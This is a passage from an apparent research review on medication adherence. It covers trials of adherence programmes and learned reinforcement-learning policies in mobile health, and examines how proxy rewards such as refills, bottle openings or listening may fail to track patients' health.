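The frail patients in the example had a good reason to skip the drug. In *Health Care Adherence and Personalized Medicine*, the economists Egan and Philipson (2014) build a theory of adherence on this idea. They argue that doctors know more about how a treatment works on average, while patients learn how it works for them.

In their model, a patient's health on the treatment in each period $t$ is $h_t = \theta + \varepsilon_t$, where $\theta$ is the treatment's true effect on her and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. She can observe $h_t$ but can't separate its two parts. She begins with the average effect in the population, $\mu$, as her best guess. After $t$ periods her estimate is

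$$\hat{\theta}_t = B_t\,\bar{h}_t + (1-B_t)\,\mu, \qquad B_t = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/t}$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is her average result so far, $\sigma$ measures how much the true effect varies between patients, and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ measures the random variation. The longer she takes the treatment, the more weight she gives to her own experience. She stops when her average result falls below a threshold. The threshold allows for the value of finding out more, so she may carry on for a while with a treatment that looks slightly worse than the alternative.

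Egan and Philipson apply the model to simvastatin, a statin, using an average cholesterol reduction of 37%, a standard deviation between patients of 14.8 points and random variation of 7.4 points. With these figures, $B_1$ is 0.8. A patient whose cholesterol falls by 20% in the first quarter would estimate the drug's true effect on her at 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 37 = 23.4%.

Two kinds of mistake remain. Some patients take the drug until they learn that it isn't worth taking for them, which the model counts as over-adherence. Others have a run of poor results by chance and stop taking a drug that would have been worth it. Because they learn nothing more about the drug after stopping, this under-adherence is permanent. Egan and Philipson estimate that over-adherence costs $57.87 per patient and under-adherence $6.52, in present value. Their paper describes the first loss as "over 80% larger" than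 the second, but by these figures it is almost nine times as large. Although only about 43% of patients in the model stay on the drug, only about 3% of those who should take it fail to do so.

This result depends heavily on price. Egan and Philipson assume that the drug costs $231 a quarter and that a patient would pay a dollar for each 0.17-point reduction in cholesterol. The drug is then worth buying only if it lowers her cholesterol by about 39% or more, which is more than the average effect. Most patients in the model are therefore right to stop, and many of the supposed over-adherers benefit from the drug, but not enough to justify its price. If the drug cost $30 a quarter and everything else stayed the same, it would be worth buying for a reduction of about 5% or more, and around 98% of patients would be right to take it.

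The model also can't show that real patients stop because they have learned something. Egan and Philipson chose two of its parameters, the random variation and the rate at which patients discount the future, to match the observed dropout pattern, a steep fall followed by a plateau. That pattern would also appear if forgetful or poorer patients dropped out first. The model assumes that patients, who can't feel their cholesterol, act on a laboratory test every three months.

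There is some direct evidence from other conditions that patients learn whether a treatment works for them. Egan and Philipson cite a study of alcohol treatment in which patients who were improving were more likely to continue. Where this happens, a reminder or a discount has mixed effects, because it keeps people on the treatment whether or not it suits them. A test that predicts who will benefit does better, since it can raise adherence among those people and lower it among the rest. A learned policy could do the same, but only if its reward can count a patient's decision to stop as a good result.

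### Trials in heart disease and diabetes

Randomised trials of adherence programmes avoid the healthy adherer effect because patients are assigned to the programme at random. Most of the large trials have involved drugs for heart disease, high cholesterol, high blood pressure or diabetes. Improving patients' health in these trials has been difficult, and in some it was difficult even to change adherence.

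*Effect of Electronic Reminders, Financial Incentives, and Social Support on Outcomes* (2017) reports the HeartStrong trial, which enrolled 1,509 patients an average of 41 days after they left hospital following a heart attack. According to NEJM Journal Watch, patients in the programme received support from staff, chances to win lottery prizes for taking their drugs, and electronic pill bottles that tracked their use and issued reminders. The programme also told a friend or relative how well they were doing. After a year, as Healthcare Dive reported, the groups did not differ significantly in adherence or in the time to death or a first readmission for a vascular event. Because the programme barely changed adherence, the trial provides little evidence about whether raising it would have helped.

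*Randomized Trial of a Pharmacist-Delivered Intervention for Improving Lipid-Lowering Medication Adherence* (Ma, Ockene and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar result for a simpler programme. In a trial of 689 patients with coronary heart disease, pharmacists made five counselling calls to those in one group. A year later, average statin adherence was 0.88 with the calls and 0.90 without them. In the group that received calls, 65% reached their cholesterol target, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

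The Nudge trial compared text messages with no messages among 9,501 patients who were late refilling prescriptions for heart and related conditions. The texts raised adherence by about 5 points at three months, but there was no clear gain at twelve months. If a messaging policy had been trained on three-month refills, the texts would have counted as a success.

Other programmes did raise adherence for a full year. *Multifaceted intervention to improve medication adherence and secondary prevention measures* (2014) describes a trial of 253 patients admitted to four American veterans' hospitals with a heart attack or a related emergency. In the programme, pharmacists reviewed and adjusted patients' drugs, taught them about their treatment and worked with their doctors, while automated calls reminded them about refills. In the following year, 89.3% of patients in the programme were adherent,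 compared with 73.9% of those who received usual care. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many patients reached their blood pressure and cholesterol targets.

The 15-point gain is in the share of patients counted as adherent, meaning that their refills covered more than 80% of days. The average share of days covered rose by only 7 points, from 87% to 94%. A programme can raise the share of adherent patients by moving people from just below 80% to just above it, and a policy trained to maximise that share would be rewarded for finding such people.

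STIC2IT enrolled 4,078 patients who had more room to improve, because their cholesterol, blood pressure or diabetes was poorly controlled and they weren't taking their drugs as prescribed. The trial randomly assigned seven medical practices to usual care and seven to a programme of pharmacist phone calls, text messages, pillboxes and progress reports, which the pharmacists adapted to each patient's obstacles to taking the drugs. Adherence rose by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 6.4). The odds of having at least one condition under control were 10% higher with the programme, but the confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 28% higher. Hospital admissions were about the same in both groups. Patients in the programme had 38% lower odds of visiting an emergency department, although this was one of several secondary outcomes. Contact with a pharmacist might also have reduced visits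 without changing adherence.

The STIC2IT researchers also ran an as-treated analysis, which takes account of whether patients received the programme. Adherence appeared to rise by 10.4 points, and the odds of controlling at least one condition by a statistically significant 24%. Some of this may be a real effect of the calls on the people who took them. But patients who answer a pharmacist's call, like the men who took their placebo, would probably have done better than other patients anyway.

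The ARTEMIS trial tested whether cost was the obstacle to adherence in 11,001 patients at 301 hospitals after a heart attack (Wang, Kaltenbach and colleagues, 2019, *Effect of Medication Co-payment Vouchers on P2Y12 Inhibitor Use*). Some hospitals gave patients vouchers that covered a year of co-payments for clopidogrel or ticagrelor, which prevent blood clots. In the voucher group, 87.0% of patients reported staying on their drug for the year, compared with 83.8% of the others. Death, another heart attack or a stroke occurred in 10.2% of the voucher group and 10.6% of the others. After adjustment, the difference in these outcomes slightly favoured the group without vouchers, but chance could explain the difference both before and after adjustment.

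The vouchers also changed what doctors prescribed. In the voucher hospitals, 36.0% of patients received clopidogrel, compared with 54.7% in the other hospitals, presumably because the vouchers made the more expensive ticagrelor affordable. ARTEMIS therefore tested a different mix of drugs as well as better adherence, so the $d$ in the formula may not have been zero.

MI FREEE, an earlier trial of free drugs after a heart attack, had slightly more encouraging results. *Opportunities for improving use of evidence‐based therapy* reports that removing charges raised adherence by 5.4 points. The main outcome, a combination of vascular events and procedures to restore blood flow, didn't improve significantly. Strokes fell by 31%, but the trial measured several outcomes, and one of them may well look better by chance.

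### Tuberculosis and HIV

The results are better for some infections. Keheala, a mobile-phone service in Kenya, asked tuberculosis patients every day to confirm that they had taken their medicine. Patients who didn't respond got further messages and then a call from a supporter. *Digital Health Support in Treatment for Tuberculosis* (Yoeli, Rathauser and colleagues, 2019) reported that 4.2% of patients with the service had an unsuccessful outcome (treatment failed, the patient died or the clinic lost contact with her), compared with 13.1% of patients with ordinary care. Losing contact is partly a measure of adherence rather than health, but it is dangerous for a patient halfway through tuberculosis treatment and for the people around her.

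A text-messaging trial for HIV, also in Kenya, measured health more directly (Lester, Ritvo and colleagues, 2010, *Effects of a mobile phone short message service on antiretroviral treatment adherence in Kenya*). It randomised 538 people who were starting treatment. Half received a weekly text asking how they were, and a health worker phoned anyone who reported a problem or didn't reply within two days. Among the texted patients, 62% reported adhering to treatment, compared with 50% of the others. In laboratory tests, the virus was suppressed in 57% of the texted patients and 48% of the others.

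If the texts worked only through adherence, the formula gives $g_m$ = 9/12, or about 0.75, meaning that about three more people had a suppressed virus for every four more who adhered. This estimate is rough because the trial was fairly small and patients may have exaggerated their adherence, but the link between behaviour and health is far closer than in any of the heart trials.

Some trials of adherence support have shown no clear benefit, in both HIV and tuberculosis. A trial of weekly text messages for 200 HIV patients in Cameroon found no clear gain in adherence. In China, Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2023) gave tuberculosis patients electronic monitors that recorded when they opened their medicine boxes, and found no reduction in poor outcomes. They noted that health workers often did not change a patient's care after the monitor showed missed doses. In the Kenyan HIV programme, someone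 phoned the patient when something seemed wrong, which may be why it did better.

### Why health often fails to improve

The most common explanation for a null result like that of ARTEMIS is that adherence rose too little, and arithmetic supports it. Suppose the trial's drugs cut the risk of a major event by a fifth in anyone who stays on them. If 3.2 more patients in every hundred stayed on them, the overall rate would fall by about 0.08 percentage points. A trial would need over two million patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, so the null result is roughly what one should have expected even if the drugs work well.

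Observational data lead to the same conclusion. *Adherence with cardiovascular medications and the outcomes in patients* pooled 15 studies and found that a 20% improvement in adherence was associated with a 12% lower risk of death. If this association were entirely causal, a 5-point gain like the one in STIC2IT would lower the risk by about 3%. That estimate is probably too high because of the healthy adherer effect.

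Some trials may also have been too short. HeartStrong and ARTEMIS followed patients for a year, and statins and blood-pressure drugs prevent more heart attacks the longer people take them. But short follow-up can't fully explain the results, because cholesterol and blood pressure respond within weeks, and the veterans' trial found no improvement in either after a year.

That trial's patients were already taking most of their drugs. The Hospitalist's *Costly intervention showed no benefit* reported that Rita Redberg, then editor of the journal that published the trial, argued that modest increases from such a high starting point might never improve outcomes, even over several years. The trial by Ma and colleagues had the same problem, since its statin users had an average adherence of about 0.9. Only about half of its patients were using a statin at all, so there was more to gain from asking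 why the others weren't.

This explanation works less well for STIC2IT, which deliberately recruited people with poor adherence and poor health. Its leader, Niteesh Choudhry, told AJMC that different patients need different kinds of help, and that researchers don't yet know how to predict who needs what. Learned policies might help predict this. But a policy trained to find the patients whose adherence is easiest to raise will find people like those just below the 80% line. It would instead have to look for patients whose health will improve if they take the drug more often.

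The last possibility is that the drug does little for the patients who start taking more of it. Reminders to take clofibrate, for example, could not have saved many lives, because the drug itself did little to prevent deaths. The pooled studies of heart drugs found no reliable link between adherence to beta-blockers and survival, even though the healthy adherer effect should have helped to produce one. In Egan and Philipson's theory, a drug can work well on average and still do little for the people who stopped, if they stopped because it wasn't working for them. We can't tell from existing trials how often this happens, because they rarely report whether the patients who responded to a programme stood to benefit from the drug.

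A null result in one of these trials is therefore weak evidence that adherence doesn't matter, but stronger evidence against using adherence as a reward. In the veterans' trial, STIC2IT and ARTEMIS, each programme would have counted as a success under a reward based on adherence, although there was little evidence that it improved health.

### When adherence is a good guide to health

Treatment for HIV comes close to the ideal case. The drugs work for nearly everyone who takes them, missed doses let the virus recover, and a blood test shows the result within months. Patients rarely stop because the drugs don't work for them, although some may stop because the side effects are hard to bear. Raising adherence among people who miss many doses should therefore improve their health, and a designer can check whether it has.

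Tuberculosis is similar, and treating it also protects other people. Egan and Philipson accept that this changes their argument, because a patient who considers only how treatment affects her may stop sooner than is good for others. The same applies to antibiotics when stopping early encourages resistance.

Adherence is a much worse guide when a drug helps some patients and harms others, when its main benefit is to relieve symptoms the patient can judge herself, or when most patients already take nearly all their doses. The woman with type 2 diabetes falls in between. Her blood sugar responds to treatment within a few months, so her clinic doesn't need to reward refills instead. The benefit to her eyes and kidneys may take decades to appear, and blood sugar is itself a surrogate for it.

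A designer who still wants to use adherence as a proxy reward should first look for a randomised trial in which a similar programme improved both adherence and health among similar patients taking the same drug. The Kenyan HIV trial would support rewarding a messaging policy for adherence to HIV drugs at similar clinics, but not rewarding a policy that can also choose the drug, as the example of drugs X and Y showed.

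## What have learned policies been rewarded for, and what did they achieve?

Learned policies that choose drugs are usually rewarded for health outcomes, but researchers have mostly tested them on old records. The best known, the AI Clinician, learned from intensive-care data how to treat sepsis, with a reward based on whether patients were alive after 90 days. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* that its apparent advantage over doctors came partly from how its designers evaluated it. Policies that choose text messages and phone calls have reached far more patients. Most of these policies are rewarded when someone opens a pill bottle, takes a walk or listens to a recording.

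Zhao finds the same split across the field. Hospital studies tend to use outcomes that matter to patients but compare policies only by their estimated value, while phone-based studies often randomise people but measure short-term changes in behaviour. Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy as a ladder in which the higher rungs depend on the lower ones. From the bottom, the six rungs are a clinically sensible statement of the problem, data that can support the comparison, an estimate of the policy's value, stress tests, trials with patients, and monitoring after launch. A messaging policy can therefore succeed in a randomised trial and still be weak on the lowest rung if its reward is a poor stand-in for health.

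### Opening a pill bottle

*The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* (Piette, Farris and colleagues, 2014) simulated 60 patients who missed doses because they doubted that their illness was serious, worried about their medicine or forgot. Each day the policy chose which of these problems to address by text, and its reward came from pill-bottle openings. In a version where a third of the patients had misreported their reasons, adherence rose from 57% to 78% over 180 days with the learned policy, compared with 73% with messages tailored to a questionnaire and 66% with simple reminders.

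These figures depend on an assumption that a text works only if it matches the patient's reason for missing doses. This favours any method that can find the match. The simulation also treated worry about side effects as a barrier for a text to overcome. Some real patients are right to worry, but a reward based on bottle openings does not capture whether a patient's worry is justified.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a similar policy with real patients. The trial, REINFORCE, enrolled 60 people with type 2 diabetes at a hospital in Massachusetts. All had an HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months, of at least 7.5%. Everyone kept their diabetes tablets in bottles whose caps recorded each opening. The researchers randomly assigned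 29 patients to receive a daily text and 31 to receive only an introductory text and occasional reminders to connect the bottles.

The policy chose five features of each text:

- whether it stressed the benefits of taking the drug, the dangers of missing it, or neither
- whether it told the patient how many days she had taken her tablets in the past week
- whether it mentioned her loved ones
- whether it reminded her or informed her
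- whether it asked her a question to think about

A program then picked a suitable prewritten message at random. The next day's reward was the share of each drug's doses she had taken, averaged across her drugs. If she took her one daily dose of one drug and one of two doses of another, the reward was (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

This reward did not include blood sugar, although the patient's starting HbA1c was among the factors that most influenced the choice of message. REINFORCE therefore used a measure of health in the state and adherence in the reward, the reverse of what worked best in the example of drugs X and Y.

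Over six months, adherence averaged 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without them. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). Some adjustment was reasonable, because the patients who got texts had less education, took more drugs and were less likely to have a partner, but it doubled the raw gap of 6.6 points. With standard deviations of about 30 points in groups this small, chance could easily produce that raw gap. The researchers had planned the size of the trial around a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

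The texts appeared to raise adherence by 33.6 points (36.6 in the paper's abstract) in patients with an HbA1c below 9%. They had no significant benefit for patients at 9% or above, who had the worst blood sugar. Lauffenburger and colleagues suggest that this could be because patients between 7.5% and 9% were more interested in help with taking their tablets in an earlier trial. They also suggest that patients at 9% or above may need stronger treatment as well as better adherence, but this fits less well, because it could explain why better adherence might not control their blood sugar but not why the texts didn't significantly improve their adherence. The difference may also be partly luck, as only 26 patients were at 9% or above.

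The trial can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of getting any text, because the control group got no comparable messages. By the end, the five features explained over 40% of the variation in daily adherence. The researchers took this as a sign that the policy had learned to send more effective messages, but a policy that sent one kind of text to reliable patients and another to unreliable ones would produce the same statistic without changing anyone's behaviour.

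The article reports only adherence, although the team also measured other outcomes. A copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah (2020) lists blood sugar at six months as the secondary outcome and shows that the team posted results to the registry in February 2023. The blood sugar result would be hard to interpret anyway, because a trial with about 30 patients in each group is likely to detect a difference in HbA1c only if it is around one percentage point, which is a large effect for text messages. According to Syfrah, a follow-up trial finished in December 2025, again with adherence as the primary outcome and blood sugar as the secondary one.

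An earlier trial did find an improvement in blood sugar. According to Lauffenburger and colleagues, 27 people with type 2 diabetes received texts encouraging exercise, and those whose texts came from a learned policy were more active and had lower HbA1c than those who got the same kind of text every week. This is encouraging, but the trial was very small, especially for one with three groups.

### Confirming a dose in Kenya

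Keheala, the phone service that improved tuberculosis outcomes in a Kenyan trial, doesn't have enough staff to call every patient who stops confirming doses. On an average day in a later trial, about 210 patients had not confirmed a dose for 48 hours, and staff made about 26 calls. In *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health*, Baek, Boutilier and colleagues (2023) used the trial's records to train a policy that chooses which patients to call.

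The reward is the number of days on which patients confirm a dose. For each patient in state $s$, the policy estimates how many more confirmations to expect over the rest of her treatment if she gets a call today, and how many if she doesn't. It then ranks patients by the difference:

$$z(s) = q(s,\text{call}) - q(s,\text{no call})$$

Suppose one patient has 100 days left, and a call would raise her confirmation rate from 30% to 36%. Another has 20 days left, and a call would raise her rate from 30% to 50%. Calling would yield 6 extra confirmations from the first patient and 4 from the second, so the policy selects the first. A policy based only on tomorrow's gain would select the second.

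This difference in time horizon mattered. In simulations, the policy of Baek and colleagues, which counted confirmations over a longer period, matched the confirmation rate of Keheala's existing rule with less than half the calls. A policy that maximised confirmations on the following day alone saved only about 3 of the rule's 26 calls.

The study tested this policy in a simulator, not on real patients. The simulator predicts only whether a patient will confirm a dose the next day, not whether they will be cured, relapse or die. The earlier trial is good evidence that Keheala's service as a whole helps people finish treatment, but it doesn't show that the patients whose confirmations rise most also improve most in health. Suppose one patient takes every pill but seldom reports it, and a call would produce 40 more confirmations. Another has stopped taking her pills, and a call would get her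 to take and confirm them on 20 more days. The policy would choose to call the first patient, even though the call wouldn't change that patient's health.

### Listening to a message in India

In India, the non-profit ARMMAN sends weekly recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers through its mMitra programme. Many women gradually stop listening. Health workers can phone some of them to encourage them to keep listening, and a learned policy chooses which women to phone each week. It gives each woman a score, called a Whittle index, that estimates how much a call would increase her listening. By 2024 the system had served 350,000 mothers.

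The choice of whom to phone seems to affect listening. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health*, report that calls increased listening when the policy chose the women, while earlier research could not establish an effect when the women were chosen at random. There is also some evidence that the recorded messages themselves are useful. ARMMAN's *Research Monitoring Evaluation Model* describes a trial that found better infant care, better knowledge among mothers and "a positive trend in birth weight". But even if the messages help on average, they may do less for women who needed a phone call to persuade them to listen.

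The 2024 study surveyed women about their knowledge and behaviour roughly nine months after the calls. Health workers tried to survey 6,448 women, and just over half answered. The main comparison paired each of 218 women whose listening had risen after a health worker's call with a similar woman who had not been due to receive one. Choosing only women who had listened more after a call should have made the calls look good, but the researchers found no firm difference in knowledge or behaviour. They attributed this to small numbers and noisy answers.

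Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Listenership*) then ran a second trial, with 34,453 women and clearer questions. They also ran the policy on the control group, without making the calls, to identify the women it would have chosen. Interviewers did not know which group a woman was in. Women who had received a call were 28% more likely to report taking calcium after the birth (p = 0.041) and scored 9% higher on a question about their baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). They were also 22% more likely to report taking iron, but the evidence for this (p = 0.098) is weaker than the abstract implies by calling the improvements in iron or calcium use statistically significant.

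I would treat these results as promising but not settled. The survey had 23 questions, so about one should have passed the usual significance threshold by luck. The comparison also left out women who had been due for a health worker's call but didn't answer it. This means women in the called group had answered both the health worker's call and the survey's, while those in the control group had answered only the survey's. Women who answer the phone more readily may also be more likely to take their supplements, just as men who took their placebo were more likely to survive. The researchers matched women on the policy's score, which removes this problem only if the score captures everything that makes a woman likely to answer.

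Another policy chooses when to call women in a similar Indian programme, Kilkari. Google's *Making every call count* reports that, in a pilot with about 17,500 participants, the proportion of calls answered rose by up to 12% in certain time slots. Answering is an even less direct measure of health than listening, since a woman can answer and hang up.

### Opening an app or taking a walk

LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial of a phone app for people with high blood pressure. When a participant arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, a learned policy decides whether to send a notification about eating less salt. Because the phone can't detect what she buys and asking her every time would be a nuisance, the policy earns a reward of 1 if she opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 if she doesn't (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*).

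Gonzalez and colleagues also explain when opening the app will stop working as a proxy. Early in the trial, someone who opens the app is probably looking for a low-salt option. By the last month, she may know which foods to choose and no longer need to look them up. The policy would then get no reward for prompting her and would send fewer prompts, even if they still helped her keep up the habit. The researchers accepted this because people also tire of notifications. Since the trial's main aim is to reduce sodium intake, they plan to examine afterwards whether opening the app was a suitable reward.

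HeartSteps, an app that encourages exercise, has a similar difficulty. According to Baek and colleagues, its learned policy aims to increase a person's activity immediately after a suggestion. Repeated suggestions lose their effect, so one version tracks how many the person has recently received. The designers also limited a separate set of messages that tell people to stand up after sitting for too long. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) checked whether an algorithm kept these messages to an average of 1.5 a day, spread evenly over the times when people were sitting. The algorithm did so on average across 82 participants, but not for every individual. The evaluation did not test whether the messages improved anyone's health.

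The reward in Oralytics, which prompts people to look after their teeth, includes a penalty for burdening users. The policy can still send an extra prompt if the expected benefit is large enough, whereas a strict limit would rule it out whatever the benefit. A penalty seems reasonable for unwanted notifications, but Zhao warns against relying on large negative rewards alone to prevent serious harms, because a policy can still cause them if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

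The DIAMANTE trial tested texts that encourage walking in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. It compared texts chosen by a learned policy with texts chosen at random and with a weekly message about mood. Including a group with random texts helps separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of being texted, which was not possible in REINFORCE. But the main outcome was the change in daily steps, not blood sugar or depression.

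*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for ADAPT, a planned trial that will use the HeartSteps app. The policy decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest some activity. Its reward is a weekly rating of how the person feels about being active. People who enjoy exercise tend to do more of it later, so the designers hope that better feelings will last longer than a brief rise in step counts. The rating is still a proxy, since the purpose is to keep people active.

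One rating for every twelve decisions makes learning slow, and too many suggestions may put people off. Among the designs that Liu and colleagues compare is one that adds a term for how useful the person finds the app:

$$R_{w+1} = Y_{w+1} + \gamma E_{w+1} - E_w$$

Here $Y$ is the estimated feeling about activity, $E$ is the estimated usefulness and $w$ is the week. The added terms largely cancel over time. If usefulness goes from 5 to 3 and back to 5, then with $\gamma = 1$ the policy loses 2 points and gains 2. The loss is an early sign that the policy is annoying someone, but the policy can't build up a high score just by raising usefulness. With discounting and no end date, the added terms don't change which policy is best. In a trial of 36 weeks, usefulness at the end still counts a little. A designer could use the same method to learn from adherence without making it the goal.

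### Has a proxy reward harmed patients?

None of these studies shows that a proxy reward harmed anyone. Most leave the effect on health unknown, because the researchers measured or reported only behaviour. The 2024 mMitra survey gives the most reason for concern, because listening rose without a clear change in what women knew or did, but the survey may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

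| System | What the policy chooses | Reward | Main result | Evidence on health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Content of a daily text | Doses taken, from pill bottles | Adherence 13.6 points higher after adjustment | Not in the main article |
| Keheala policy | Whom to phone | Days with a confirmed dose | Same confirmation rate with under half the calls, in simulation | None |
| mMitra | Whom to phone | Listening to recorded messages | More listening | Some self-reported behaviour, such as taking calcium |
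| LowSalt4Life 2 | Whether to send a prompt | App opened within 30 minutes | Trial not finished in November 2025 | Trial's main outcome is sodium intake |
| ADAPT | Whether to suggest activity | Weekly rating of how activity feels | Trial planned for autumn 2026 | None yet |

One trial that did measure health also shows that engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit. It compared an app with human coaching for 368 adults at risk of type 2 diabetes. Patient Care Online's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial* describes the app as using reinforcement learning. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that 63.9% of the people offered the app completed the programme, compared with 50.3% of those offered a coach. Completion alone would have favoured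 the app, but the two groups had similar results on the trial's targets for weight, exercise and blood sugar.

Evidence of harm is also lacking partly because most of these policies can only send a message or arrange a call, and a doctor has already chosen any drug involved. A poor message usually wastes a little of the patient's time, though it could persuade her to continue a drug that is bad for her. These trials therefore provide very little evidence on whether rewarding adherence would be safe in a policy that also chooses the drug.

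### How payment sets the reward

The choice of reward can depend on what the organisation using the policy is already paid to achieve. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, gives Star Ratings to the private health plans it pays for, and good ratings can earn plans bonus payments. The ratings include the proportion of members whose refills cover at least 80% of days for diabetes drugs, certain blood-pressure drugs and statins. A plan that trains an outreach policy to improve its rating will therefore reward it for refills, and will gain most from members just below 80%. A member who stops taking a statin because of muscle aches can lower the rating as much as one who forgets to take it.

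ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that began in July 2026, pays for measured control of long-term conditions instead. Singh and colleagues explain that each measure has one target for control and another for minimum improvement, such as a fall of 15 mmHg in systolic blood pressure or of one percentage point in HbA1c. Providers earn the outcome payment if at least half of their patients reach either target. These targets reflect health much more directly than refill counts do, but once 52 of a provider's 100 patients have reached one, the provider has little financial reason to work on the patients furthest from both targets.

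Singh and colleagues, who work for a company called Altitude, propose training a treatment policy on targets like these. Their reward has three milestones and a cost for each action:

$$R = w_G\,\mathbb{1}[\text{first improvement}] + w_O\,\mathbb{1}[\text{intermediate step}] + w_C\,\mathbb{1}[\text{control}] - \rho(a)$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the patient first reaches that milestone and 0 at all other times. The $w$ terms are weights, and $\rho(a)$ covers the burden and expense of action $a$. Deaths and heart attacks are rare, so milestones give the policy much more to learn from. The company has tested the method only on simulated patients with high blood pressure or diabetes. In the diabetes simulation, a version that learned more from the doctors it rated as more capable did 15 percentage points better on its measure of time to control than one that learned equally from all doctors.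 The rating depends partly on how well a doctor's choices fit the goals of this kind of payment contract.

ACCESS has two kinds of target, but Singh and colleagues' reward has three milestones. They added the intermediate milestone themselves and suggest giving it at least as much weight as the others, although they argue that the payment rules, not an analyst, determine the weights. A patient can reach this milestone by moving up to the full dose of a drug, even if her blood pressure hasn't changed, so the policy could earn a reward for prescribing more.

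Another problem is that the policy is rewarded only once for each milestone. In the earlier example, the diabetic patient could take a drug that kept her blood sugar within target for the first two of four visits or one that did so for the last three. With a reward for every visit within target and $\gamma = 0.95$, the first drug scored 1.95 and the second 2.71. If the reward is instead a single point for reaching control and holding it for two visits, the first drug scores 1 and the second 0.95, so the policy recommends the first, whose effect fades. Singh and colleagues mention loss of control as a possible addition to the reward, and a designer who used their formula for a lifelong disease would need to include it.

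## How can a policy be trained for health when patients follow only some of its advice?

A policy rewarded for health can still give poor advice. Its training records usually list the drugs ordered, not the doses taken, so it learns the value of recommending a drug to people who adhere as past patients did.

### Orders and doses

That may be what a doctor needs, as long as future patients take the drug at the same rate. If adherence changes, the policy can recommend the wrong drug. In the example of drugs X and Y, a policy trained on orders would value X at 6.0 and Y at 5.4, and recommend X. Suppose the clinic then replaces the nurse who phoned new patients with an automated message, and average adherence to X falls from 60% to 50%. X is now worth 5.0, less than Y, but the policy still recommends X.

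The reverse can happen too. If patients in the records took X only 40% of the time, the policy recommends Y. It will keep recommending Y even after a once-weekly version of X raises adherence to 80% and the value of recommending X to 8.0. In both cases the program has learned only the product $p \cdot g$, so nobody can update one factor and keep the other.

A policy that sets doses can be dangerous if the drug effects it predicts already reflect missed tablets. Suppose patients take half their tablets on average, and an order for 40 mg lowers blood pressure by 10 points. If the effect is proportional to the amount taken, taking every tablet lowers it by 20 points. A patient who moves to a nursing home, where staff give her every tablet, will get twice the effect that the policy predicts, and she may faint.

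Introducing the policy can change adherence. Doctors probably prescribed a given treatment mostly to patients they thought would cope with it. If their reasons are missing from the records, a policy that recommends the treatment more widely will reach people less likely to take it. Patients may also trust a program's advice more or less than their doctor's.

The obvious remedy is to estimate $p$ and $g$ separately and to keep measuring $p$ after launch. This requires data on what patients took, such as refill records or readings from electronic bottle caps. In the Canadian hepatitis C study, Langevin divided each patient's time on the drug, taken from the treatment start and stop dates, by the standard course of 8 or 12 weeks. But this measure also counts a patient as a poor adherer if her doctor switched her to another drug.

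Estimating $g$ is harder because patients who take a drug differ from those who don't. The reanalysis of the Coronary Drug Project needed dozens of repeated measurements to correct for these differences. Randomly encouraging patients to take a drug can let us estimate the effect of taking it without comparing those two groups.

### What random encouragement reveals

Suppose 2,000 patients have a prescription for the same drug. The clinic phones a randomly chosen half of them to encourage them to take it. Of the patients it phones, 70% take the drug, compared with 40% of the others. A year later, the patients it phoned have an average health score of 53, and the others have an average of 50.

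The coin toss made the groups alike, apart from chance, so the calls caused the 3-point difference. If a call can affect health only by getting someone to take the drug, the whole difference comes from the 30% of patients whose behaviour the calls changed. Those patients must have gained 3 / 0.3 = 10 points each. In symbols,

$$g_m = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[A \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid Z=0]}$$

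where $Z$ is 1 if the clinic phones the patient, $A$ is 1 if she takes the drug and $Y$ is her later health. This is the formula for adherence programmes, $\Delta H = \Delta p \cdot g_m + d$, solved for $g_m$ with $d$ set to zero. The estimate of 9/12 for the Kenyan HIV trial came from the same calculation.

Statisticians call $Z$ an instrumental variable, or instrument. It must change how many people take the treatment, affect health only through the treatment, and be unrelated to hidden causes of good or bad health. The calls must also not dissuade anyone from taking the drug, or the 10 points would no longer be the average gain among the people they persuaded to take it.

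Choosing who gets a call by coin toss guarantees only that the calls are unrelated to hidden causes of health. A pharmacist who phones about tablets may notice that the patient is breathless and send her to a doctor, and the calculation would count that benefit as an effect of the drug. The estimate is also unreliable when the calls barely raise uptake. If they had raised it by only 3 percentage points, a chance difference of half a point in average health between the groups would have produced an estimated drug effect of 17 points.

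### What to take and what to recommend

Learning a policy requires working out which patients benefit, so the program has to repeat this calculation for each kind of patient. *A semiparametric instrumental variable approach to optimal treatment regimes under endogeneity* (Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2019) shows when this gives the best rule. It covers a choice between two treatments (one of which can be no treatment) where hidden factors may affect both what people take and how well they do.

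To find out what each kind of patient should take, Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen must also assume that, among patients whose records look the same, those who respond more to encouragement don't gain systematically more or less from the treatment. The data then identify the best rule, but not how much health it would produce. To estimate that, they make the stronger assumption that encouragement changes uptake by the same amount whatever a patient's unrecorded characteristics.

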